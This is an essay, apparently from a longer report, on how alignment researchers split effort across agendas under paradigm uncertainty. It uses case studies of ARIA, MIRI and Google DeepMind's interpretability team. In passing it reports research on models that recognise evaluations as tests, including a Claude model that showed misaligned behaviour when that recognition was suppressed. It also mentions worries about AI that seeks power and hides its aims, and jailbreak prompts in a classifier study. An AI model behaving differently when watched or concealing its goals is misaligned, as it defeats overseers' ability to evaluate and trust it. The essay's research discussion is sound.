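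A field has difficulty dividing its effort because nobody assigns people to agendas. The philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out in 1990 that if scientists all work on the approach they consider most promising, and agree on which one that is, nobody works on the other. He suggested that a desire for credit can solve this problem. Suppose the people working on whichever approach succeeds share the credit equally. If a hundred researchers all work on continuity, each expects 0.70 units of credit. The first to switch to the other approach is less likely to be right but expects 3.0 units, because they would share the credit with nobody. With square-root returns, people keep switching until about 84 remain on continuity, which is also the best split for the field.

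A good alignment paper about today's models earns citations and job offers whether or not the paradigm lasts, so credit in alignment doesn't work quite like this. If continuity work earned credit as though *p* were 1, and the alternative still had only a 30% chance of earning any, about 92 of the hundred would stay.

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how such a community changes as results come in. In simulations published in 2007 and 2010, each scientist uses whichever of two methods looks better so far, then updates on their own results and those of their contacts. When everyone sees everyone's results, unlucky early results can persuade the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections learned more slowly but settled on the better method more often. Stubborn initial opinions had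 a similar benefit, though stubbornness combined with few connections could keep a community divided for too long.

Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Interest in it collapsed after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, and recovered only in the 1980s. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found that limited communication helps only when the better method is hard to identify, and the better alignment agenda probably is.

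Teams have a reason not to copy each other's stop conditions. If every monitoring team used the same threshold, one misleading test could lead them all to abandon the agenda.

### Anthropic's portfolio

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a "portfolio approach" that hedges across three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe.

- **Optimistic.** Techniques that already exist, such as training on human ratings, are largely sufficient. Anthropic might then move some effort towards helping policymakers with the structural risks of AI.
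- **Intermediate.** Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expects its safety research to matter most here.
- **Pessimistic.** The problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

The statement names a response to each scenario, which is more than most research plans do. It doesn't give the scenarios' probabilities, the share of staff working on each, or the observations that would lead the company to switch responses. Anthropic warns that signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, and says it should therefore assume it could be in one until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't. That is a good default, but outsiders can't tell what evidence would be sufficient.

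Anthropic's portfolio covers different levels of alignment difficulty much better than it covers different AI paradigms. In 2023, the research Anthropic was most excited about included interpretability, ways to supervise more capable models, and the study of how models generalise. Nearly all of it involved experiments on large neural networks, and the company argued that some safety methods can work only on large models. If a very different kind of AI became dominant, much of the portfolio could lose value at once.

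Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised version. The closest is Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a personal view adapted from a document for colleagues there. It argues that current models are pretty well aligned, but that this is little evidence against scenarios where alignment is hard, because the conditions that would make it hard have mostly not arisen yet.

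Hubinger's revised risk estimates also show how a portfolio can be updated. In early 2024 he had given a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining alone would cause catastrophic misalignment, and by late 2025 the evidence had led him to lower this to 1–5%. He had given a 20–25% chance that training AI on long tasks in the real world would select for systems that seek power and hide their aims. He still considered this the most worrying possibility, since developers had done little training of this kind. He didn't say how many people should work on each problem.

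### Work that survives a change of paradigm

Researchers can also hedge by doing work that should be useful under any paradigm. In the earlier formula for an agenda's value, this raises *D*, the agenda's worth if continuity fails, without requiring a second agenda.

In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, written around the start of 2022, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies abstraction, recommends seeking principles that will still hold after a paradigm change. His model is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. Her proof covered only classical physics, but the principle carried over to quantum mechanics. Wentworth hopes for the same from results such as his Telephone Theorem, according to which information passed on over a long enough distance is either completely lost or almost perfectly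 preserved. He expects some version of the result to survive even if the definitions of "information" and "distance" change.

Wentworth says he doesn't work directly on the next paradigm because he doesn't know what it is, and because knowing a few faults in the current framework still leaves too many possible replacements. General principles narrow the search, as the principles of classical physics did for quantum mechanics.

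Wentworth's cautionary example is the interpretability team led by Chris Olah, now at Anthropic. The team did impressive work on image networks and then, as far as Wentworth could tell, started almost from scratch on transformers. He advised such teams to look, at a minimum, for tools that work on both. This is probably the most practical part of the essay, because a team can try it before a new paradigm arrives by applying a method developed on transformers to a state-space model and publishing what still works. To recognise durable principles in general, Wentworth mostly recommends trusting one's instincts, with simplicity and generality as clues.

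Wentworth also predicted that the next paradigm was less than five years away. That period is nearly over and transformers are still dominant. But he counted changes as small as the move from image classifiers to image generators, so the arrival of models that reason at length in text might qualify.

General work has a price, since it will usually be less useful than work designed for the paradigm that actually arrives. Suppose it achieves a fraction *r* of what the right specialised agenda would. With linear returns and no chance to switch later, a team at *p* = 0.70 should prefer general work if *r* is above 0.70. If the team could instead wait to see whether the sign appears and then switch for free, specialising would be worth

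0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.81,

so *r* would have to be above 0.81. General work is therefore most attractive to people who would find it hard to switch, or who expect no warning.

Some researchers doubt that alignment needs this kind of insurance. In a forum debate, one participant argued that many fields, such as medicine and computer chess, progress mainly through small improvements that fit together. They thought the current paradigm might well last until AI can replace human researchers at everything, in which case today's methods only have to work until people hand the research over to AI. They thought careful, laborious use of current methods could reduce the risk from a handover to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and were open to a considerably lower figure.

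Their opponent thought a paradigm change before superintelligence was almost certain. They also objected that people who understand only current systems could not tell whether an AI's alignment research would still work after the next change, and might approve work that looked good but later failed. The first participant replied that people could assess the AI's judgement without evaluating that research. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether it is safe to hand over research that people can't check, and only partly on how long the current paradigm lasts.

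Hubinger supports having AI do most of the work on the hard problems, but gives several reasons for people to work on them too. The handover to AI will probably be gradual, and the AI researcher must be aligned. People will also struggle to direct or test an AI on research they have never attempted, and a race between developers might leave too little time at the end. These seem like good reasons not to put off the hard problems, but they are weaker support for research that is independent of any paradigm, because Hubinger's list of priorities consists of work on neural networks.

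*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* (2024) suggests judging a line of alignment research partly by whether it is likely to lead to better ones. Its "paradigms" are ways of doing alignment research, not ways of building AI. One reply suggests asking whether the work is valuable only if the researchers are right about a lot of things, or whether much of its value comes from discovering where they are wrong. Teams could ask this when they write their crux lists. For example, interpretability researchers who find out why their tools fail on a new design learn something useful about that design, which they would not learn by only improving their scores on the old one.

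### How the field divides its staff

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed picture of the field, estimating how many full-time staff work on each agenda.

| Agenda | Estimated staff | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly adjusting models to improve their behaviour | More than 500 | Language models scaling smoothly to AGI, among much else |
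| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | Neural networks, and often the details of transformers |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 10–100 | Reasoning in readable text |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | No particular design |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | No particular design |
| "High-actuation spaces" | 1–10 | A theory of goals that applies to any kind of hardware |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | AI that learns more like a brain |

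The "high-actuation spaces" agenda is explicitly meant for a change in AI paradigm. Its researchers think later AI may run on something other than today's chips and linear algebra, in which case probes and similar methods would not transfer. So they want to infer a system's goals in a way that does not depend on what it runs on.

These are rough estimates. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, and the largest figure includes the teams that refine commercial models at most labs. According to the project's *Methodology* page, the review uses only public information, can list the same people under several agendas, and doesn't collate funding figures. It is therefore less clear how the field divides its money than how it divides its people.

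Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people by organisation and uses a narrower definition of safety work. It finds about 604 people in technical AI safety. Eight are at organisations classed under agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, and one works on brain-like AGI. These nine make up 1.5% of the total.

The allocation model can convert that share into an implied probability of continuity, *p*. Putting 98.5% of effort on continuity is the best split if *p* is about 0.89 with square-root returns, or 0.985 with logarithmic returns. The true hedge is probably larger than 1.5%, because this count misses general work by people at bigger organisations. If the hedge were 5%, the implied probabilities would be 0.81 and 0.95. Work on current systems also has immediate value, which the model leaves out and which justifies giving that work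 a somewhat larger share. Even so, someone who puts continuity at 70% and thinks returns diminish at least as fast as a square root should probably conclude that the field hedges too little.

The field could correct this through hiring, without asking anyone to change agenda. McAleese estimates that the number of technical staff grows by 21% a year, or about 127 people. If all of one year's newcomers joined the hedge, its share would rise from 1.5% to about 19%. But hiring alone would be far too slow after a real change of paradigm. If nobody left their current agenda, it would take more than six years to raise the share from 1.5% to 72%, which is optimal under logarithmic returns at *p* = 0.28.

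### When hedging is a mistake

The common worry that hedging spreads talent too thin is fair for a small team that tries to pursue three agendas at once, but less so for a field of 600 people. It may even be a reason for a bigger hedge. By McAleese's count, the three active agent-foundations organisations have five people, two people and one person. Groups that small may be below the size at which a research programme becomes productive, so the next few people to join could contribute more than the first few did. A funder unwilling to support a group of useful size might do better not to fund one at all.

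Short timelines are a more serious objection. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, it will probably resemble current models, and a new agenda won't be ready in time. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, *p* is 0.95 if AI arrives early and 0.50 if it arrives late, and the hedge can help only if it arrives late. Continuity work is then useful with probability 0.725 and the hedge with probability 0.25, so under logarithmic returns the best split would put 74% of effort into continuity work. If the chance of early arrival is 90%, that share rises to 95%. A high chance of short timelines therefore shrinks the hedge a lot, but only near-certainty eliminates it.

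A short deadline doesn't always favour work that will soon be obsolete. Wentworth spent about five years at start-ups that typically had two years to show results but replaced their code within one. In hindsight, the things that outlasted the code, such as knowledge about users, mattered most. An alignment team should likewise compare the time until transformative AI with the time its methods usually stay current.

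Hedging can also become an excuse for never deciding. A lab that assigns a few people to every possible paradigm can claim it prepared for any outcome, and a token project may protect the main agenda from criticism. But a serious second agenda can make it easier to leave the first, since firms with a single project tend to persist with it too long. The two cases differ in whether the lab changes how it divides its effort when the evidence changes.

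A team that hedges should therefore publish the probability behind its split, its guess about how quickly returns diminish, and the split it would adopt after each result it expects to see. The six-person monitoring team, for example, could put four people on monitoring and two on internals now, then change to two and four if the sign appears, or five and one if the review date passes without it. Anyone could then question the team if its split was still four and two after the sign had appeared.

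## How alignment agendas have changed in practice

Few organisations have publicly explained why they dropped an alignment agenda. The fullest accounts come from a British research funder, an institute in California and an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. None of the three appears to have written down beforehand what would make it change course. Their accounts are therefore evidence of what happens without such a commitment, including how long people take to act and who eventually suggests changing course.

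### The round that ARIA cancelled

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The plan was to keep frontier AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower applications, for jobs such as balancing an electricity grid, and mathematical proofs that each application was safe for its job. A "gatekeeper" would check the proofs before anyone used the applications. Dalrymple hoped that working examples would build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only with checks of this kind.

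The programme had three parts: tools for writing and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. The machine-learning part made sense only if general-purpose models would not soon acquire the necessary skills by themselves. ARIA (2025) set aside £1 million for up to five teams to develop proposals. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the main round, then offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. The call opened on 25 June, and applicants had until 1 October to write a proposal of 30 to 50 pages and secure at least £3.6 million in conditional funding from other sources.

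ARIA stopped the £18 million funding round shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He was responding to a trend across "the last four or five frontier models". He now expected that many of the skills the round was meant to develop would arrive soon without the funding.

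Even so, Dalrymple had not thought of cancelling. He told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed once he realised that this was a real option, and the chief executive approved it in a call.

The evidence had built up for most of a year before the decision, which took one conversation and one call. Dalrymple had already believed the round would probably fail but still expected to run it. A review date in June, before applications opened, would have made cancellation an explicit option and might have saved the applicants a summer's work.

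The run of surprises could have triggered such a review. If each model had been as likely to fall short of Dalrymple's expectations as to exceed them, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of four in a row exceeding them, and a 1 in 32 chance of five. If he had fixed his expectations when he designed the programme, a single wrong guess about the pace of progress could explain the whole run. If he had revised them after each model, he was revising too little each time. Two models in a row would exceed expectations by chance a quarter of the time, so two surprises would not be enough reason to cancel a programme, but they might be enough to hold a meeting.

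ARIA's call even contained most of a stop condition. ARIA asked applicants to propose measures of success, establish what off-the-shelf tools could already do, and predict how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. The grant's value is only the difference between the scores with and without it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a funded team would raise a score from 20% to 80% by the end of 2027. The grant adds 40 points if general-purpose models would reach 40% anyway, but only five if they would reach 75%. ARIA could have made this forecast itself and named the level at which it would cancel.

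### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA kept the tools and moved the £18 million to them. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new thesis for the programme from May 2026, says the overall direction changed because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now tries to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where AI could help produce software with proofs that it meets its specification.

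By then Ammann had become programme director and Dalrymple had moved to an advisory role. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also dropped the planned second round of applications in physical infrastructure, but let the first-round projects finish. It states that rapid progress had falsified the founding hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Later in 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals for security software on a rolling basis. Funded teams worked in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacked each system they verified.

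The part of the programme that ARIA kept also depends least on the paradigm, because a proof checker can accept or reject a proof without any information about the system that wrote it. But someone still has to get useful work out of that system. Ammann lists as open questions whether alignment methods will keep working across large advances in capability or changes of paradigm, and whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. That assumption already has a date, and it would become a stop condition if Ammann also specified how to measure steerability, what threshold to use, how to respond if it is crossed, and who decides whether it has been.

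Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple also cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. By Bayes' rule, a drop that large requires evidence 8 to 19 times as likely if AI does not cause extinction as if it does. Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had expected and was optimistic that weaker, aligned models could help people oversee stronger ones.

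This update differed from the one behind the cancelled round. Faster progress alone would give most people in the field a reason to raise their estimate. Evidence about how models behave lowered it, and that evidence is reassuring about transformative AI only to the extent that the continuity assumption holds. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Hubinger and Greenblatt expressed similar reservations.

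Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, reached a similarly hopeful view and left his AI safety job in December 2025, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Dalrymple, by contrast, stayed on as an adviser to a programme whose purpose had changed.

### MIRI's bet on a different kind of AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has changed direction more often than any other alignment organisation described here. According to its January 2024 strategy statement, its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It spent several years building communities concerned with existential risk, and from 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations.

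In 2017 MIRI bet heavily against the current paradigm by starting a set of mostly confidential projects to find new foundations for building AI that people could align. Nate Soares, its executive director at the time, wanted foundations that did not depend on methods like gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to their parameters. MIRI was trying to invent a new paradigm itself, while most researchers who doubt that the current one will last are waiting for someone else to do it.

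MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that this project had "largely failed". A year earlier, the institute had described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the work to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They also thought AGI might arrive too soon for such slow research to be worth continuing, even if it might eventually succeed.

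MIRI's new arrangements during the pandemic may have hastened its decision to leave the 2017 research. Many of its researchers had moved into shared houses in rural areas. MIRI found that they got feedback sooner there, spent more effort on experiments relevant to their cruxes, and changed direction more often. It called this decision the biggest of those changes. The researchers were talking to each other more but had no new kind of evidence.

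Some staff left, others tried to rescue the work, and the agent-foundations team continued at its existing size. But MIRI had no better agenda to move to. It had lost faith in its own approach, and its opinion of other approaches had not improved. In the switch-point formula, this means the value of staying had fallen sharply while the value of the alternatives remained low. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for plans, writing up its views and supporting smaller projects.

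In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while the public and policymakers were taking the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff, making it seem more plausible that dangerous AGI would need few or no further algorithmic advances.

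That last point is evidence for continuity. MIRI concluded that technical research was unlikely to succeed unless policy gave the field more time, though others might have taken the same evidence as a reason to study language models. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI.

The statement includes a dissent from a staff member, Lisa Thiergart, who thought that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She expected more impact from persuading AI labs and building scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years, a range whose longer end falls in January 2027. Publishing a disagreement beside a decision takes little effort and makes the decision easier to judge later.

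### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's team came closest to testing its agenda before changing it. Much of its work in 2024 concerned sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating the concepts that overlap in a network's activations. An autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions *d*ᵢ and approximates each activation vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *b* is a constant and nearly all of the numbers *f*ᵢ, called latents, are zero for any given input. Training trades the accuracy of this reconstruction against the number of latents in use. Researchers hoped that each latent would represent one concept that people could understand.

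For much of that time, the team judged its progress by the same trade-off. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, calls this a significant tactical error, because nobody knew what a somewhat smaller reconstruction error meant for what autoencoders could do. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported the team's results in March 2025, reasoned that a tool that would one day help with ambitious safety problems should already let people do something new.

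They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model. They predicted that a classifier restricted to a few latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation vector.

The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. The test included new "jailbreaks" (wordings meant to trick a model into helping with a harmful request) and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. Each score below is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

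| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One latent | Much worse, even on the training data | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the first probe | About 0.048 below the first probe |

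The last row is the most informative. Losing what the autoencoder discarded hardly affected performance on familiar prompts, but it reduced performance more than twenty times as much on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected autoencoders to have an advantage. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between their classifiers and the linear probe.

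Autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. A latent that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so the researchers could remove that clue. The linear probe might otherwise have relied on it, so the autoencoders may have contributed to the probe's near-perfect score, even though the probe outperformed them.

Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had also found that autoencoders did poorly at steering models and at making them forget information. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reported similar failures at classification, but two of its five authors were on the Google DeepMind team, so it was not fully independent. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues recalled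 that they had really wanted autoencoders to win, but that promising results kept vanishing when they looked hard for a strong rival method.

Researchers still disagreed about what the experiment had tested. One critic argued online that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten an ordinary probe, so the failure was better evidence about where interpretability is useful than about autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, replied that he had changed his mind because of many failures together, including the technique's known flaws and the shortage of convincing successes. Smith and colleagues conceded that in hindsight they were unsure whether an ideal autoencoder should have won. They had made a prediction without deciding what its failure would mean, a decision that double crux is supposed to force.

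Later evidence supports their decision more directly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. A team that measured only how well its autoencoder reconstructed the data could therefore have missed most of the features without noticing.

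The team kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring data and models but stopped prioritizing work to improve them. It said it might return to that work if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the main flaws. Few teams state any condition for returning to an agenda. This team did, but it did not define "significant" progress.

### From reverse-engineering to practical tests

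Nine months later, Google DeepMind's team announced a broader change. The team had given up the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. It would instead choose problems that seemed important for making AGI go well and measure its progress on concrete tasks. Its existing techniques struggled with long written reasoning and with agents that use tools. Newer models also behaved in ways more worth studying, such as recognising when researchers were testing them.

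Its leading example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

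The team now aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction shows promise, and to drop it if it doesn't. It advises researchers who want to keep exploring without a concrete test to set one more time limit and not to extend again. It also recommends talking to someone outside the project when the time is up. The team adopted these practices after deciding that it had spent too long on the wrong measure. They are the nearest things to stop conditions in any of the three organisations' accounts.

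The rules apply to projects that last weeks, and the team has no equivalent rules for its larger bet on continuity. It expects that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. It also argues that a strategy of trying hard to understand the newest models will adapt to a change of paradigm. It considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors, but thinks the likely form of these models is still too uncertain for productive research. Waiting may be right, but the team does not specify what would lead it to start this research.

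Its arguments were not new either. The announcement thanks Rohin Shah for having been right about many of these points "well before we were", and credits Shlegeris, Greenblatt and several others with making them earlier. The team had already heard the case for changing, but found it persuasive only after later experience. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda introduced the change by describing case studies that had influenced his thinking.

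### Plans that researchers publish every year

Annual plans show smaller changes. Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like successor to language models, wrote in *My AGI safety research* (2024) that he would most likely begin 2025 by thinking more broadly about safe AGI and eventually return to reverse-engineering human social instincts. *My AGI safety research* (2025) reports that he spent much of the year applying what he already knew to technical alignment, which he found much harder. He had made great progress on how drives such as compassion might work in the brain, and sensed diminishing returns from more neuroscience. Social instincts remained one of eight strands of his research that year.

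Byrnes has changed his method, but he has worked on the same threat since 2019, through nearly the whole rise of large language models. The threat is that someone will reproduce the brain's main learning algorithm, which he considers different from language models and more powerful.

John Wentworth's plans have changed even less. *The Plan* (2023) proposed resolving basic confusions about agency and abstraction, using the results to build interpretability that generalises, finding a good alignment target among an AI's internal concepts, and pointing the AI's search process at that target. *The Plan* (2025) says that this has not changed much in several years and refers readers to the 2023 version for the full argument. Wentworth does not regard the plan as the only route to success. He looks for obstacles that many possible plans share, which partly explains why news about one kind of AI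 would seldom change his plan.

This kind of stability is hard to interpret. If a researcher expects language models to be overtaken, the models' progress may be weak evidence about what comes next, and it would be foolish to change plans with every new model. But a researcher whose view was mistaken would also keep the same plans. Comparing intended and completed work each year tests whether a researcher is following the plan. To test the plan itself, Byrnes could also list a few things that language models should still be unable to do a year later, and Wentworth could list results that his theory should have produced by then.

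### What prompted the changes

The organisations' own explanations point to several causes, often in combination.

| Change | New kind of AI | Disappointing results | Faster progress or too little time | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI leaves its 2017 research (2020) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIRI turns to policy (2023) | No | Yes | Yes | Agreement looked more likely |
| Google DeepMind reduces autoencoder work (March 2025) | No | Yes | No | No |
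| ARIA cancels its machine-learning round (2025) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind turns to practical tests (December 2025) | Arguably | Yes | Partly | No |
| ARIA adopts a new thesis (2026) | No | No | Yes | Agreement looked less likely |

Only one entry in the second column arguably counts as a new paradigm. Long written reasoning and tool use made networks harder to reverse-engineer. Korbak and colleagues would probably call this shift a new paradigm, while Genewein and colleagues would call it an evolution of the old one. ARIA's machine-learning round lost its purpose because the current paradigm did better than planned. A team that listed only signs of a new paradigm would have missed that, so a stop condition should also cover cases where ordinary progress makes the work unnecessary.

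The rise of language models is an earlier and clearer case of a new kind of AI. According to Transformer, prominent researchers were debating in 2019 whether AI would ever grasp human values, when the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Pretraining on human text then gave models much of that understanding as a by-product. Researchers still had to make models act on it, but one of the field's central problems had changed without anyone solving it in its original form.

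Paul Christiano argued early on for preparing to align "prosaic AGI", built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that AI has developed as he expected, but argues that people wrongly took his successful predictions as support for OpenAI's research and strategy. Predicting the paradigm correctly does not show that a particular agenda within it will help. The essay also contends that researchers could always find a scenario in which the work they wanted to do was useful. The essay is a polemic, but this claim is a fair reason to treat the explanations in the table with some caution, since nearly all of them come from the people who made the decisions.

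### Judgment, conversation and rules

With that caution, the cases suggest that agendas change more through judgment and conversation than through rules. At ARIA, a private doubt led to a decision after a colleague asked a question. At MIRI, two leaders lost hope while their researchers were living and talking together. Google DeepMind's experiment mattered, but Nanda's team still had to judge how much weight to give one failure among many, and its members disagreed.

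None of these organisations tried a rule, so their experience doesn't show that judgment works better than one. Some elements that a rule could include do seem to have helped. The person who proposed stopping ARIA's round did not run the programme, which fits the evidence that a new decision-maker is less attached to a failing project. Google DeepMind's researchers said that without concrete tasks to test autoencoders on, they would have struggled to reach their conclusion with any confidence.

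The sample also leaves out every agenda that ended without a public statement. When a researcher takes another job or a small team's grant runs out, there may be no public record, and MIRI's confidential projects could have gone unrecorded too if Soares had not written about them. Agendas that should have changed but did not are also missing. Organisations that publish their failures are probably quicker than most to notice them, so the usual delay may be longer than the year or so that these cases suggest. The sample may also undercount agendas that ended because of a rule set in advance, since a lab that met an internal stop condition and moved its staff would have had little reason to announce it.

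## Why researchers seldom act on such commitments

Nobody seems to have documented an alignment team that published a complete stopping condition, saw it met and carried on. In most known cases, researchers either made no commitment, as at ARIA, or made one too loosely worded for anyone to show that they had broken it. Korbak and colleagues' clause about publishing monitorability results is an example of such loose wording. Christiano's promised updates after an Olympiad gold were more exact, but outsiders can't check them. The best-supported claim is therefore that researchers seldom make commitments they could clearly break.

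It is harder to say whether alignment researchers would keep better commitments. The evidence comes from other fields, where political experts, neuroscientists and bank managers recorded predictions or plans in advance and somebody checked what they did next. Most of their questions resolve sooner than those in alignment research, but they also had reasons to want to have been right.

### Experts who bet on their own theories

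Over almost twenty years, Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports the best-known result, that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. The project also tested whether experts changed their minds when events contradicted their predictions. Tetlock called these predictions "reputational bets".

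Before the event, each expert stated their confidence *c* that their own understanding of the situation was right. They also gave the probability *a* of an outcome if it was right, and the probability *b* of the same outcome if the main rival view was right instead. After the event, Tetlock asked for their confidence again. If the outcome had occurred, Bayes' rule required a new confidence of

*ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*).

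All three inputs came from the expert, so Tetlock was measuring whether people honoured their own numbers.

How much experts changed their beliefs depended on how they thought. Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they explained most things with one big idea, and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's 2005 book, gives the average change as a share of what Bayes' rule required.

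| | When the forecast was wrong | When the forecast was right |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |

In some cases hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

These shortfalls are large enough to keep a team from reaching its stop condition. In the running example, the team starts at 0.70 on continuity and sees a sign that should take it to 0.28, below its switch point of 0.31. A team that updated like a fox would only fall to 0.45, and one that updated like a hedgehog to 0.62, so both would stay with their agenda. For the fox to reach the switch point, the sign would have to be about 64 times as likely under departure as under continuity, when 5.25 times should be enough. The hedgehog would stay even after proof of departure, because moving 19% of the way from 0.70 to zero leaves it at 0.57.

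The hedgehogs' uneven updating also builds up over time. A hedgehog with a confidence of 0.70 would fall to 0.62 if the sign appeared (a 25% chance) and rise to 0.81 if it didn't. The hedgehog's expected confidence after the check is therefore 0.76, so looking for evidence makes it more confident on average, which can't happen to a consistent forecaster. The fox's expected confidence stays at 0.70.

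Tetlock also found that experts seldom considered that their view might be wrong when they made a forecast. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they almost always gave the odds that would hold if they were right. A monitoring team that did this would give the sign a 10% chance, its probability under continuity, although the team's own beliefs imply 25%, and would therefore be underprepared.

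The 59% and 19% figures may not hold for other people or settings. Hedgehogs made bolder predictions, so Bayes' rule required them to update more when they were wrong. Someone who had carelessly called an outcome nearly impossible might be right to update less than the rule requires, but should then admit that the original estimate was careless. Collins adds that the experts were answering a survey with no serious stakes. An alignment team's stakes are much higher, which could make it more careful or more defensive.

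### Seven ways to have been right

LeCompte lists seven defences that experts used after a bad forecast. Each translates easily to alignment research, and a well-written commitment can include an answer to most of them.

| Defence | What an alignment researcher might say | What could answer it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "Those tasks were too easy to need written reasoning." | An agreed check on the tasks |
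| Something else intervened | "Text would have stayed readable without the price war." | A condition that applies whatever the cause |
| It almost happened | "The score was 19%, and the threshold was 20%." | A rule for close results |
| Only the timing was wrong | "The new paradigm is still coming, just not by 2028." | A deadline, and a cost for extending it |
| Nobody could have predicted it | "Architecture is too chaotic to forecast." | The forecast the researcher gave beforehand |
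| It was the right mistake | "Preparing for deceptive models was worth it anyway." | A stated value for the work if the assumption fails |
| It was bad luck | "We always said there was a 10% chance of a false alarm." | An update worked out in advance |

Any of these could be true. The sign has a 10% chance of appearing even if the current paradigm continues, so its appearance could be bad luck. But Bayes' rule already accounts for that chance, so a researcher who cites bad luck as a reason not to update is counting it twice.

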